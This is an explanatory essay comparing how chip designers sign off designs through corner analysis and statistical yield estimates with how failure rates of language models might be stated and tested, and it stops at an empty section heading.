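# Worst-Case Corners and Statistical Yield: What Chip Design Suggests for Certifying AI Behavior

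## What does it mean to certify something whose behavior varies?

Sign-off is the set of final checks that a chip design must pass before its maker releases it for manufacture. The checks apply to the design, but customers buy physical chips, and no two come out quite alike, so a designer at sign-off is making a promise about chips that do not exist yet. Designers can support that promise in two ways. They can check that the design works at its corners, which are combinations of extreme values of manufacturing or operating parameters. Or they can estimate its parametric yield, which is the fraction of chips without gross defects that will meet their speed and power specifications.

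Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, have a similar problem. A model can complete a task and then fail the identical task an hour later, and nobody can list in advance all the requests that users will send. Chip design offers only an analogy. The two fields have separate literatures, and a method from one applies to the other only where the variation is similar.

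### Why copies of one chip differ

Process variation means the unavoidable differences between manufactured transistors and wires that share one design. A modern integrated circuit goes through more than 150 processing steps, according to Gupta and Papadopoulou's *Yield Analysis and Optimization*, and any of them can drift. IEEE Spectrum's *The Threat of Semiconductor Variability* gives two examples. A slight change in the optics of the tool that prints the circuit pattern makes transistors longer and therefore slower. A deposition chamber that runs too cold grows a thinner insulating layer, so the transistors leak more current. Such drift pushes every transistor on a chip in the same direction, which creates differences between chips, between wafers (the silicon discs that carry many chips), and between production lots.

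Other differences arise inside a single chip. Manufacturers fire dopants, atoms of another element, into the silicon, and these atoms help set the threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on. Nobody can control exactly how many atoms arrive or where each one ends up. A transistor's channel, the strip through which current flows, once held tens of thousands of dopant atoms, so the randomness averaged out. *OpenYield* (2025), a benchmark suite for memory circuits, puts the number at about 100 in a 20-nanometer transistor, and *Goldilocks Failures* (Nassif, Kleeberger and Schlichtmann, 2012) puts it nearer 40. With so few atoms, two transistors a few dozen nanometers apart can behave differently.

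*A Yield Model for Integrated Circuits* (Najm, Menezes and Ferzli, 2007) treats each transistor's deviation as the sum of a die-to-die part, which is the same for every transistor on one die (a single chip), and a within-die part. An engineer who measures a thousand transistors on one chip therefore learns a good deal about the within-die spread but gets only one reading of the die-to-die part.

The effects on finished chips are large. *Parameter Variations and Impact on Circuits and Microarchitecture* (Borkar, Karnik and colleagues, 2003) plots measurements of Intel microprocessors from a single wafer. Clock frequency varied by 30% and leakage current by a factor of about 20. Chips that have passed their factory tests still differ. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports measurements of GPUs in five large computing centers, each of which had bought only one model of processor. Performance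 varied by 8% on average and 22% at most, and outliers ran up to 1.5 times slower than the median.

Even a single chip's speed varies. Its supply voltage droops as its circuits switch, and heat slows it down. Borkar and colleagues show a thermal image of a processor with hot spots of 120°C in the core, while the cache, its fast local memory, is near 70°C. Engineers call these differences environmental variation because they arise during use, not manufacturing.

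### Dead chips and slow chips

A speck of contamination can bridge two wires and leave a chip that does not work at all. Gupta and Papadopoulou call the loss from such gross defects catastrophic. In a parametric failure, the chip computes correctly but runs too slowly or draws too much power. The cost of a parametric failure depends on the market. Microprocessor makers sort chips by speed and sell the slower ones for less, whereas a chip for one specific application may have to meet a standard to be sold at all.

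Nassif and colleagues make the same distinction based on operating conditions. An output with a short circuit to ground gives a zero at any clock frequency, voltage or temperature. A chip with a soft failure is right some of the time, depending on its operating conditions. They then show that the distinction isn't always clear. A memory cell holds one bit by settling into either of two stable states. In a simulation, they shifted the threshold voltage in one half of a cell, and a large enough shift eliminated one of the states. The cell could then store only a zero, as if a wire in it had shorted, although every connection was intact.

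Nassif and colleagues count a failure as effectively hard when it persists over the whole practical range of operation. They agree that a higher supply voltage would revive the cell, but point out that no chip can take an unlimited voltage. So whether a cell is dead or merely weak depends partly on the range of conditions that someone wrote into the specification.

### Why one model gives different results

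A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero the software takes the most likely token, and the output should, in theory, always be the same.

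A language model's output can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) describes the lab's demonstration, in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature zero gave 80 different completions. With software that does the arithmetic in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

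Differences in wording do no harm if every version is right. Outcome consistency matters more for certification. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses this term for whether an agent succeeds or fails in the same way on repeated attempts. Recent models still vary a great deal in this respect. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command-line terminal and automated tests grade the result. They tested five configurations, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Between 27% and 42% of tasks passed on some runs and failed on others, depending on the model. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same model failed at least once in the five runs.

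Five runs make a small sample, and the measured instability also varies. On another benchmark, Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through two campaigns with the same configuration. In one, 25% of 87 tasks changed score band. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, 46% did.

Random sampling does not explain all of this variation. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then removed the sampling randomness, including the batch effect, from three smaller models. Two became more reliable and one became less so. For all three, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts was still lower than the average success rate, which means that some tasks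 succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%.

Inputs vary as well. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that users paraphrase, reorder their requirements, add irrelevant context and correct themselves halfway through. An agent that behaves consistently with one wording may not do so with another. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much outputs vary in GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. At temperature zero, about 24% of outputs were distinct when the prompt stayed the same, and 57% when it changed slightly.

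### Two kinds of claim

A developer or chip designer could certify a product whose behavior varies by claiming either that it works at every point in a given set (an every-point claim) or that it fails with probability below *p* on a given distribution (a failure-rate claim). *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) compares the two kinds of claim for neural networks, including one that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions.

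The every-point claim has a meaning only once someone fixes the set of inputs, such as a range of positions and speeds for the two aircraft, and defines a test for failure. Webb and colleagues write the test as a function *s*(*x*) of the input *x*. The network fails wherever *s*(*x*) ≥ 0, and a single failing input in the set refutes the claim.

The failure-rate claim needs the same test and also a probability distribution *p*(*x*), which states how likely each input is. The probability of failure is then

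P(failure) = ∫ 1[*s*(*x*) ≥ 0] *p*(*x*) d*x*,

where 1[…] equals one for a failing input and zero otherwise. The integral adds up the probability of all the inputs that fail. For a product in use, the relevant *p*(*x*) is the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that the product will actually meet. Suppose a model always fails on one type of request, and one request in a million is of that type. If the type becomes a thousand times more common, the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model has not changed at all.

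Webb and colleagues prefer the failure-rate claim for most applications. They argue that answering the every-point question with a counterexample doesn't show how robust the network is, and that proving there is no counterexample can take too much computation. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, go further and call worst-case definitions too strong for practical networks, because real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. That assumption is reasonable for a camera on a road but much less so for a public chatbot, whose users may deliberately search for a prompt that makes it fail. A low average failure rate offers little protection against such users.

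In the aircraft example, the same input always gives the same result. A language model can pass on one draw and fail on the next with the same input, so "works at every point" is ambiguous. It could mean that no draw ever fails, or that the probability of failure at each point stays below some limit. The second reading makes a rate part of the every-point claim. The failure-rate claim has to average over draws as well as inputs, and this can hide how failures are distributed. A model that always fails on 1% of inputs has the same failure rate as one that fails 1% of the time on every input, but retrying a failed input will usually work on the second model and never on the first.

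A failure rate also needs a unit, because the probability of a defined failure is different per query, per conversation and per hour. If a model fails on one in 10,000 queries and failures are independent, about one in 500 conversations of 20 queries contains a failure.

### A worked example

Borkar and colleagues found that threshold voltage varied from chip to chip along a normal distribution, or bell curve, in a production process with 180-nanometer features. Three standard deviations came to about 30 millivolts, so one standard deviation, or sigma, which measures the typical distance from the mean, was about 10 millivolts. A high threshold makes a transistor slow. Suppose a chip misses its speed target whenever its threshold is above the mean by more than a certain limit. The chips beyond that limit form the tail of the distribution, and their share of all chips is the failure rate per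 chip.

Monte Carlo sampling estimates such a rate by drawing random cases and counting how many fail. An engineer would draw 10,000 threshold voltages from the bell curve, simulate the chip at each one, and divide the number of failures by 10,000. The table gives the exact share for four possible limits and the number of failures the engineer should expect.

| Limit above the mean | Distance in sigmas | Share of chips that fail | Expected failures in 10,000 draws |
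|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mV | 2 | 1 in 44 | 228 |
| 30 mV | 3 | 1 in 741 | 13.5 |
| 40 mV | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.3 |
| 60 mV | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001 |

At two sigmas the method works well. At three, the count will typically fall between 10 and 17 by chance, so the estimate is rough. At four, nearly three such experiments in four would find no failures, and an engineer who sees none cannot tell a rate of one in 32,000 from one in a billion. More draws would help, but simulating them is slow. IEEE Spectrum describes a library of 1,000 circuit blocks that takes about an hour to simulate once and more than a month to simulate 1,000 times. The last rows also assume that the bell curve holds far beyond anything anyone has measured.

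The same procedure applies to a language model. A tester draws inputs from the deployment distribution, makes one rollout (one complete sampled run of the model) on each, and counts the failures. Rare failures pose the same difficulty too. Chip designers had to deal with it because a single bad cell can ruin a memory array, and *OpenYield* puts the tolerable failure rate at less than one cell in ten million. They still sign off on such designs, using both corner checks and yield estimates. What does that combination suggest about how to state an acceptable failure rate for an AI model and test whether the model meets it?

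## How does corner analysis work, and what does passing it guarantee?

Corner analysis tests a design only at extreme values of the parameters that vary, on the assumption that a circuit which works at the extremes will also work in between. Najm describes the usual procedure in *On the Need for Statistical Timing Analysis* (2005). The engineer sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, such as the length of a transistor's channel. A corner is a combination of these limits, one for each parameter, such as the longest channel with the highest threshold voltage. The engineer simulates the circuit at each corner and accepts the design if it meets its specification at all of them.

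The limits usually lie three sigmas on either side of the mean, which covers 99.73% of a normal distribution. In the earlier threshold-voltage example, the limits are 30 millivolts above and below the mean.

Designers work with a few standard process corners for transistors. Digital circuits use two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, and each corner's name gives the speed of both. At the slow-slow corner, signals are most likely to arrive late. At the fast-fast corner, the transistors leak the most current, and a signal may arrive too early. At slow-fast and fast-slow, one type is faster than the other. Engineers also count typical-typical as a corner, although it is the center of the range. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Process Corner Explosion* (2018), João Geada of the software company Ansys describes the corners as the edges of a box around whatever comes out of the foundry, or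 chip factory.

Supply voltage and temperature add dimensions to the box. *GLOVA* (2025), a paper on automated circuit design, gives a typical set of 30 combinations, made from the five process corners, two voltages (0.8 and 0.9 volts) and three temperatures (−40, 27 and 80°C).

One design has to pass all of them, and this condition is easy to get wrong. Kong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PVTSizing 2.0*, write it as

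*h*ᵢⱼ(*X*) ≥ 0 for every specification *i* and every corner *j*,

where *X* is a single list of transistor sizes and *h*ᵢⱼ is the margin by which the circuit meets specification *i* at corner *j*. Their program searches for such an *X*. To save time it simulates only some of the corners at each step, mainly those where the circuit is still failing, and for each corner it keeps a record of one design it has tried. The records can belong to different designs, so every corner may show a pass when no single design passes everywhere. The program therefore accepts a design only after testing it on the full set of corners. It found one in all 40 runs on four test circuits.

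### Too many corners

If each of *n* parameters has two limits, there are 2ⁿ corners. Chandu Visweswariah of IBM used 2²⁰, just over a million, as an example in a tutorial (Visweswariah (2004), in *Statistical Analysis and Design*). Engineers don't run a million timing checks on a design. They ignore the parameters that matter little and use the foundry's process corners in place of many others, but the remaining choices still multiply. Carey Robertson of the software company Mentor told Semiconductor Engineering that three transistor corners, five wire corners, two temperatures and two voltages require 60 simulations.

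Published counts of corners vary widely. *SetupKit* (2025) gives 20 to 30 combinations of process, voltage and temperature for designs below 10 nanometers. In *Taming Corner Explosion In Complex Chips* (Semiconductor Engineering, February 2023), Hitendra Divecha of Cadence, which sells tools for checking corners, says that makers of mobile and high-performance chips sign off at 300 or 400 corners. Divecha adds that the designer of a simple connected device may run the bare minimum and add some margin. Five years earlier, a colleague of Divecha's described customers who checked 800 to 1,100 combinations. The three figures probably count different things, so they do not show a trend.

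*New Game, New Goal Posts* (Kahng, 2015) lists several causes of the growth in the number of corners. A chip has many operating modes, including test modes, and its timing has to be right in each. Newer ways of printing fine wires add corners for every layer that uses them. A large chip may also have more than 20 regions with separate power supplies, and where two regions meet, one supply can be high while the other is low.

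Engineers use dominance to shorten the list of corners. If a circuit is always slower at one corner than at another, a pass at the slower corner makes the other check unnecessary. In Najm's example, a short channel makes a transistor fast, so an engineer looking for the shortest delay need not try a long one. If every parameter's effect on delay had a known direction like this, two corners would be enough for any *n*, one for the longest delay and one for the shortest.

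Kahng explains why real circuits do not allow this. At a low supply voltage, logic gates (the small groups of transistors that compute) are slower when cold, and at a high voltage they are slower when hot. A chip that runs near the crossover must be checked at both temperatures. Voltage also affects gates and wires differently. In a 20-nanometer process, raising the supply from 0.7 to 1.2 volts might halve gate delay but shorten wire delay by only 2%. On the slowest paths, wires account for 2% to 5% of the delay at low voltage and 30% to 50% at high voltage. The worst wire corner therefore depends on the voltage, and a corner that looks redundant in one mode may be the worst in another.

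The choice of corners depends partly on experience. Magdy Abadir, then at the software company Helic, told Semiconductor Engineering that teams do most of their work at a fairly mild corner because they couldn't meet their performance goals at the most extreme one. They run the harsher corners in the last month or two and fix what they can. Abadir called this "a very non-scientific endeavor."

*First-Order Incremental Block-Based Statistical Timing Analysis* (Visweswariah, Ravindran and colleagues, 2004) argued that corner analysis can be both pessimistic and risky. Engineers make worst-case assumptions at the corners they check, and few real chips would match those assumptions. They may also miss failures at the corners they skip, and these failures appear only after manufacture.

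### Why a pass implies no particular yield

Checking every corner would remove the risk from skipped corners, but the engineer still would not know what fraction of chips will work. Three-sigma limits cover 99.73% of each parameter's distribution, but Najm shows that passing at those limits does not imply a yield of 99.73%, because the yield depends on how the variations combine.

Take a signal that passes through *n* gates in a row. Its delay is the sum of *n* gate delays, and suppose that each varies independently with standard deviation σ. At the slow corner every gate is 3σ late, so the signal is 3*n*σ late. On real chips some gates are slow and others fast, and the differences partly cancel. The standard deviation of the sum is only √*n* σ, which puts the corner 3√*n* standard deviations from the mean. Write Φ(*x*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* sigmas. A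 design that only just passes at the fast and slow corners then has a yield of

*Y* = Φ(3√*n*) − Φ(−3√*n*).

With 100 gates and a σ of one picosecond, the slow corner makes the designer allow for 300 picoseconds of extra delay. The actual standard deviation of the total delay is 10 picoseconds, so an allowance of 30 would give a yield of 99.73%.

Now let *n* signals travel side by side while the circuit waits for the slowest. The delay is the maximum of *n* variations. At the slow corner every signal is 3σ late, so the slowest one is also 3σ late, and the designer allows for exactly that. But a chip fails if even one of its signals is later. Each signal has a chance of 1 in 741 of exceeding the limit, and the chance that none does is Φ(3) multiplied by itself *n* times. Najm also subtracts the tiny chance that all of them arrive more than 3σ early:

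*Y* = Φⁿ(3) − Φⁿ(−3).

For 100 signals this is about 87%. The table gives the failure rates that follow from the two formulas.

| Number of variations | Failures if delay is their sum | Failures if delay is their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 370 |
| 4 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 186 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 75 |
| 100 | practically none | 1 in 8 |

Circuits that pass at the same limits can thus be greatly overbuilt or fail on one chip in eight. A real chip has many parallel paths, each a chain of gates, so its delay combines sums and maximums. Najm concludes that one cannot say in general whether corner analysis is overkill. A design that passes with room to spare will do better than the formulas give, but calculating how much better requires the distribution of the chip's delay, which designers rarely know during design.

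Najm also mentions another way to read the limits. An engineer can treat them as the edge of normal production and assume that a chip outside them would probably fail anyway, for reasons unrelated to speed. A pass then does support an every-point claim about the chips inside the box, as long as the circuit is never slower elsewhere in the box than at its corners. It still gives no yield figure, because nobody has counted the chips outside.

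Najm and colleagues propose keeping the corner check but replacing the 3 in 3σ with a number δ, chosen so that a design that passes at δσ will reach the yield its maker wants. They call this setting a virtual corner. In the two simple cases above, with 100 variations and a target yield of 99.73%, δ would be 0.3 for the sum, which makes 3σ ten times too strict, and about 4 for the maximum, which makes 3σ too lenient.

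Much of the trouble with corner analysis comes from variation inside a single chip. A process corner sets a parameter to the same extreme value for every transistor on the die, which suits die-to-die variation but not within-die variation. A check that ignores the cancellation between fast and slow gates on one die may demand more margin than the circuit needs, as a commentary in Communications of the ACM points out.

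The same simplification can hide failures. The memory cell that Nassif and colleagues simulated failed because of a shift in only one of its halves, and a corner that shifts both halves equally doesn't test for that. Najm and colleagues note that covering such mismatches would take an overwhelming number of corners, and *GLOVA* recommends combining corner checks with Monte Carlo sampling for this reason. How much within-die variation matters for timing was disputed in 2005, when Najm cited a study of microprocessor frequency that found its effect small and manageable.

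### Measuring the pessimism

Excess margin wastes power, because a designer who must satisfy an unrealistic corner makes the circuit faster than it needs to be. Kahng calls margin synonymous with overdesign, cost and lost competitiveness. Too little margin can be worse, since a large share of the chips may then miss their specification.

Chan, Dobre and Kahng, in *Improved Signoff Methodology with Tightened BEOL Corners* (2014), measured the pessimism of the corners for wires. (BEOL, for "back end of line," refers to the layers of metal wiring above the transistors.) For each signal path they calculated

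α = 3σ / Δ*d*,

where 3σ is the extra delay three standard deviations out in a statistical calculation, and Δ*d* is the extra delay at the corner, both relative to typical wires. Suppose a corner adds 60 picoseconds to a path and the statistical figure is 24. Then α is 0.4, and the designer has to allow for two and a half times as much extra delay as three sigmas would require. If α is above 1, the corner underestimates the variation.

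On one test circuit, most of the slowest paths had an α below 0.5 at whichever corner slowed them more. Conventional wire corners set every metal layer to the same extreme, but a path usually runs through several layers, which do not all vary together. In 92% of the paths that Chan and colleagues examined, no layer held 60% or more of the path's wire.

Some paths had an α above 1 at one corner. A wire's delay depends on its resistance and its capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage. At the corner with the highest capacitance, the wires are thick and wide, which lowers their resistance, so a path sensitive to resistance may hardly slow down or may even speed up. The corner with the highest resistance usually covers such a path's worst delay, so designers have to check both corners. Paths about equally sensitive to resistance and capacitance change little at either corner because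 the two effects cancel. The conventional corners have little or no pessimism to remove for these paths.

A tightened corner multiplies every deviation in the wires by a factor below 1, such as 0.6. Because of the balanced paths, Chan and colleagues do not apply it to a whole design. They measure how much each path slows down at the two conventional corners. If the slowdown exceeds a threshold at either one, they may test the path at the tightened corner. Otherwise, they keep the conventional ones. The paths that slow down most get the easier test because the conventional corners exaggerate their slowdown most, by adding up extremes that hardly ever occur together.

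They tried this on three designs with a factor of 0.6, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between similar variations in layers that share a set of manufacturing steps. The number of paths with timing violations fell from 170 to 0 in the smallest design, from 246 to 20 in the next, and from 1,422 to 1,078 in the largest. The tightened corners did not underestimate the three-sigma delay in any of these tests.

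Chan and colleagues assumed the correlation of 0.5 because they had no manufacturing data. With a stricter factor of 0.5, about a quarter of the paths in the smallest design qualified for the tightened corner if the layers varied independently, but none did if the correlation was 0.5. A designer who wants to remove pessimism safely therefore needs statistics from the foundry, which a plain corner check does not require.

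### Why engineers still use corners

Those statistics are hard to get, whereas an engineer needs only limits to run a corner check. Kahng reports that the sigmas are unstable and that foundries are unlikely to commit to them. This is one reason Kahng gives for why full statistical timing, which carries whole distributions of delay through the circuit, had not spread widely by 2015.

A corner check also gives a pass or a fail. Marc Swinnen of Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that engineers do not much like Monte Carlo analysis because it gives them a probability curve instead. Kahng suspects that design teams need a clear way to know when they are done. Najm and colleagues consider the pass-or-fail result a weakness, since a designer learns almost nothing from a bare pass about how robust the circuit is. Both views are reasonable. A team with a fixed release date needs a rule for when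 to stop, but deciding where to use the remaining margin requires knowing how close each part is to failing.

The strongest practical argument for corners may be that they let engineers divide the work. Each engineer can check a separate block of the chip against the same corners and timing limits, and improve it until it passes. If every block and every connection between blocks passes at a corner, the whole chip passes at that corner. Yields are harder to combine because the yield of the whole chip also depends on whether the blocks fail on the same chips. If a chip has 100 blocks and each works on 99.9% of chips, the overall yield is 99.9% when all the blocks fail on the same chips, but 90% when each fails on different ones. Najm points out that an engineer with a delay distribution for one block cannot tell what yield that block should reach without knowing about the rest of the chip,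 much of which may not exist yet.

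## What does a yield target add, and why does industry mix the two?

A chipmaker who knows only that a design passed at its corners cannot say how many chips will run at a given speed. Engineers can estimate this before manufacture with statistical static timing analysis (SSTA). Ordinary static timing analysis adds up delays along the paths that signals can take through a circuit, whatever the input. It gives each path's slack, the time to spare between a signal's arrival and the moment the clock needs it, which is negative if the signal is late. Mishagli, Koskin and Blokhina (2024), in *Statistical Static Timing Analysis of VLSI as the Statistics of Correlated Extremes*, describe how SSTA replaces every fixed delay with a probability distribution, so the result is a distribution too.

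### From distributions to a yield curve

An SSTA program has to keep track of which variations the parts of a circuit share. Visweswariah (2007), in *Fear, Uncertainty and Statistics*, approximates a circuit's performance as its mean plus one term for each parameter that varies. Each term is the parameter's deviation multiplied by the circuit's sensitivity to it. For the delay of a single gate, take one parameter *G* that has the same value all over the chip and another, *R*, that belongs to this gate alone. Then

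*d* = *d*₀ + *aG* + *bR*,

where *G* and *R* count sigmas from the mean. In a row of *n* identical gates, the independent terms partly cancel, as in Najm's chain of gates, but the shared terms add up in full, to *naG*. With 100 gates and *a* equal to *b*, the shared variation therefore spreads the path's delay ten times as widely as the independent variation does.

Where several signals meet, the circuit waits for the latest, so the program has to compute the distribution of the maximum arrival time. Mishagli and colleagues point out that no general formula exists for this when the delays are correlated, as they usually are. Some programs follow selected paths from end to end and may miss one that affects the timing. Others go through the circuit gate by gate and approximate the maximum at each.

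Write *D* for the delay of a chip's slowest path and *T* for the length of a clock cycle. The yield at that clock speed is

*Y*(*T*) = P(*D* ≤ *T*).

Suppose *D* follows a bell curve with a mean of 500 picoseconds and a standard deviation of 20 picoseconds. The table gives the yield at five clock speeds.

| Clock speed | Length of a cycle | Chips that are fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 GHz | 476 ps | 12% |
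| 2.0 GHz | 500 ps | 50% |
| 1.9 GHz | 526 ps | 91% |
| 1.8 GHz | 556 ps | 99.7% |
| 1.7 GHz | 588 ps | all but about 5 in a million |

A firm can now weigh the speed it advertises against the number of chips it can sell at that speed. About 9% fewer chips qualify at 1.9 GHz than at 1.8 GHz, so the higher rating pays off only if buyers will pay about 10% more per chip. A firm that sorts its chips by speed can do better by selling most of those that fail at 1.9 GHz as 1.8 GHz chips.

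The distribution also affects which repairs are worth making. Visweswariah gives the example of two late paths with slacks of −60 and −50 picoseconds. A conventional report ranks the first as worse. If the two have the same spread and always rise and fall together, the first is indeed slower on every chip. If they vary independently, the second will be slower on some chips, and repairing only the first will not fix those chips. Visweswariah calls the probability that a path is the slowest on a chip its criticality, and uses the phrase "a scalar at any cost" to mock the habit of reducing the whole yield curve to one number.

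### How much depends on correlation

In an example from Visweswariah's 2004 tutorial, a chip must pass 100,000 timing checks, and each check passes on 99.99% of chips. The yield also depends on how correlated the checks are. If they are perfectly correlated, the same few chips fail every check, and the yield is 99.99%. If they are independent, the yield is 0.9999^100,000, which is about 0.005%, or one working chip in 22,000.

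The example can also be worked backward, from a target yield to how strict each check must be. If the checks are perfectly correlated, a yield of 99.73% allows each to fail on one chip in 370, which puts the limit 2.8 sigmas above the mean. With 100,000 independent checks, each may fail on only one chip in 37 million, which puts the limit at 5.4 sigmas. Real chips fall between these two cases because their paths share die-to-die variation and often some gates.

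*PrimeShield Design Robustness Analysis and ECO Overview* (Bargal, 2021) describes a program sold by the software company Synopsys that accounts for these correlations by Monte Carlo sampling. Each random draw produces a "virtual chip" on which all the paths share the same variation. The program runs an ordinary timing analysis on the virtual chip and records its worst slack. After 100,000 draws, the engineer can count how many virtual chips met the target frequency. The method needs no formula for the maximum of correlated delays, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the variation data.

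### What a designer may average over

A yield calculation averages over variation. According to Visweswariah's tutorial, designers may treat process variation statistically, but they must bound voltage and temperature, because a chip has to work anywhere in the operating range its maker promised.

A maker can test its finished chips and discard the ones that manufacturing variation has made too slow, so those failures never reach customers. Failures caused by operating conditions, such as a hot afternoon, happen after the chip is sold, and the customer bears them. Suppose that every chip of some design fails above 80°C, that the maker has promised operation up to 100°C, and that chips spend 1% of their working hours above 80°C. Averaging over temperature gives a success rate of 99%, even though no chip meets the maker's promise. The maker may not know that 1% either, since it depends on where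 customers put the chips and how hard they run them.

In symbols, the yield under this rule is

*Y* = P(slack ≥ 0 for every voltage and temperature in the promised range),

where the probability covers manufacture alone. The formula combines an every-point claim about the environment with a failure-rate claim about the factory. The "for every" has to stay inside the probability. If 1% of chips fail only when cold and a different 1% fail only when hot, an engineer who checks each temperature separately will find a yield of 99% at both, but only 98% of chips are good. One corner is enough when the same conditions are the worst for every chip.

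Recent practice with memory circuits follows this pattern. Siemens' *Google team accelerates high-sigma bitcell validation with Solido Design Environment* (March 2026) describes how engineers at Google first searched for the worst corner for each operation of a memory cell, such as reading or writing, then ran a statistical analysis at that corner to a six-sigma standard. This saves a lot of computation. According to *Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (2026), such circuits often need yield estimates at more than 25 corners. Plain Monte Carlo needs over 1,000 simulations at each corner, which adds up to weeks of computation for a memory circuit of only 32 transistors.

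### Why full statistical timing did not spread

IBM pioneered statistical static timing analysis (SSTA). *IBM to Offer 'Statistical Timing' Solutions for Chip Designers* (2005) advertised a program that covered the full range of process variation in a single timing analysis, with less pessimism than corners. In 2007, IBM's Visweswariah predicted that the industry would adopt statistical optimization in phases by the 23-nanometer generation. In 2015, when leading manufacturers were already making chips at 16 and 14 nanometers, Kahng reported that IBM used SSTA in production but that elsewhere it seemed to remain "perpetually in the future."

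Part of the reason is that foundries would not commit to the statistics and design teams wanted a clear point at which a design was done. IBM may have been the exception because it ran its own factories in those years, so its designers did not depend on an outside foundry for the data. Kahng adds that SSTA was complicated to deploy and offered little benefit over simpler statistical methods that were then emerging.

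Najm's objection that a block has no yield target of its own also counted against SSTA. In Najm's view, tool developers were building programs to propagate distributions without explaining what a designer should do with those distributions.

Computing time was another obstacle. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Low Power Meets Variability At 7/5nm*, James Chuang of Synopsys says that working out the correlations between the billions of paths on a large chip requires exhaustive Monte Carlo simulation, which could take years. He counts this among the top reasons the industry did not apply SSTA broadly. Li Ding, also of Synopsys, says in the company's *Revolutionizing Pre-silicon Design Robustness Analysis with Li Ding* that statistical robustness analysis was never feasible beyond a small block. Both were promoting a faster product, but their account fits Kahng's.

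One recent paper, Darvishi's *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025), disagrees and refers to the "widespread adoption" of SSTA for advanced chips, although it also calls ordinary static timing analysis the primary method. The disagreement may be partly about terms. Cadence's *Addressing Process Variation and Reducing Timing Pessimism at 16nm and Below* describes sign-off tools that use an SSTA engine to carry statistical data through a circuit. An engineer could reasonably call that statistical timing, even if the tool still runs at corners and never calculates the chip's yield.

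### Corners for the die, statistics for the gates

Most of the industry settled on using the two methods for different kinds of variation. In Synopsys' *Improving Design Robustness with PrimeShield* (2021), Ding describes the traditional practice as using corners for global (die-to-die) variation and a statistical method for local (within-die) variation.

A corner suits the shared term in the gate formula but overstates the independent one. For example, each gate in a 16-gate path might have a delay of 10 picoseconds at the slow global corner and a local sigma of 0.5 picoseconds. If the engineer assumes that every gate is also three local sigmas slow, the path needs 24 picoseconds of extra time. Statistically, the path's local sigma is √16 × 0.5 = 2 picoseconds, so a three-sigma margin adds only 6 picoseconds.

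Foundries changed their corners to work with the statistical tables. Kahng explains that the older slow-slow corner, SS, includes the mismatch between transistors on one die, so designers who combined it with the tables would count this local variation twice. A newer corner, SSG, includes only global variation and leaves local variation to the tables.

The tables themselves have become more detailed over time. The table below compares the three main kinds, mostly on the basis of Kahng's account.

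| Method | What it stores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced on-chip variation (AOCV) | A margin that shrinks as a path has more gates and grows as it covers more of the chip | Treats all gates as identical, with identical loads |
| Parametric on-chip variation (POCV) | One relative sigma for each type of gate | Ignores the effect of load and of the input signal's slope on the spread |
| Liberty Variation Format (LVF) | A sigma for each combination of load and input slope | Takes a great deal of simulation to fill in |

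AOCV, which became mainstream at 40 nanometers, counts the gates on a path and looks up the margin for that count. POCV instead adds up the squares of the sigmas along the path, as in the 16-gate example. LVF also stores separate sigmas for early and late arrival, because real delays do not follow a symmetrical bell curve. At low supply voltages, the distribution has a long tail on the late side. Marc Swinnen, then at Cadence, told Semiconductor Engineering that timing libraries can now record this skew too.

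Chip design still relies on Monte Carlo sampling, but most of it now happens earlier and on a smaller scale. Siemens' *Advanced Solutions for LVF .lib Sign-off Verification using Machine Learning* notes that every data point in an LVF library requires its own Monte Carlo analysis. The simulations cover single gates, and designers can reuse the results on every chip they build from that library.

The finished sign-off is a mixed claim that, at each chosen combination of global process corner, voltage and temperature, every path has positive slack even with, say, three sigmas of local variation. Teams still get the pass-or-fail result they wanted and can still check blocks separately, but they don't get the chip's yield. POCV gives a pass rate for each path, as Chuang told Semiconductor Engineering, but not the correlations between paths, and Visweswariah's 100,000 checks show how much those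 correlations matter.

Designers compensate for the missing figure by adding margin. Vic Kulkarni of Ansys told the same outlet that teams may add 1% or 2% in various places until the total reaches 10% or 15%, and that some designs meant for 2.1 GHz end up at 1.8 GHz. The global corners also remain pessimistic, especially those for wires.

### Sign-off in 2025 and 2026

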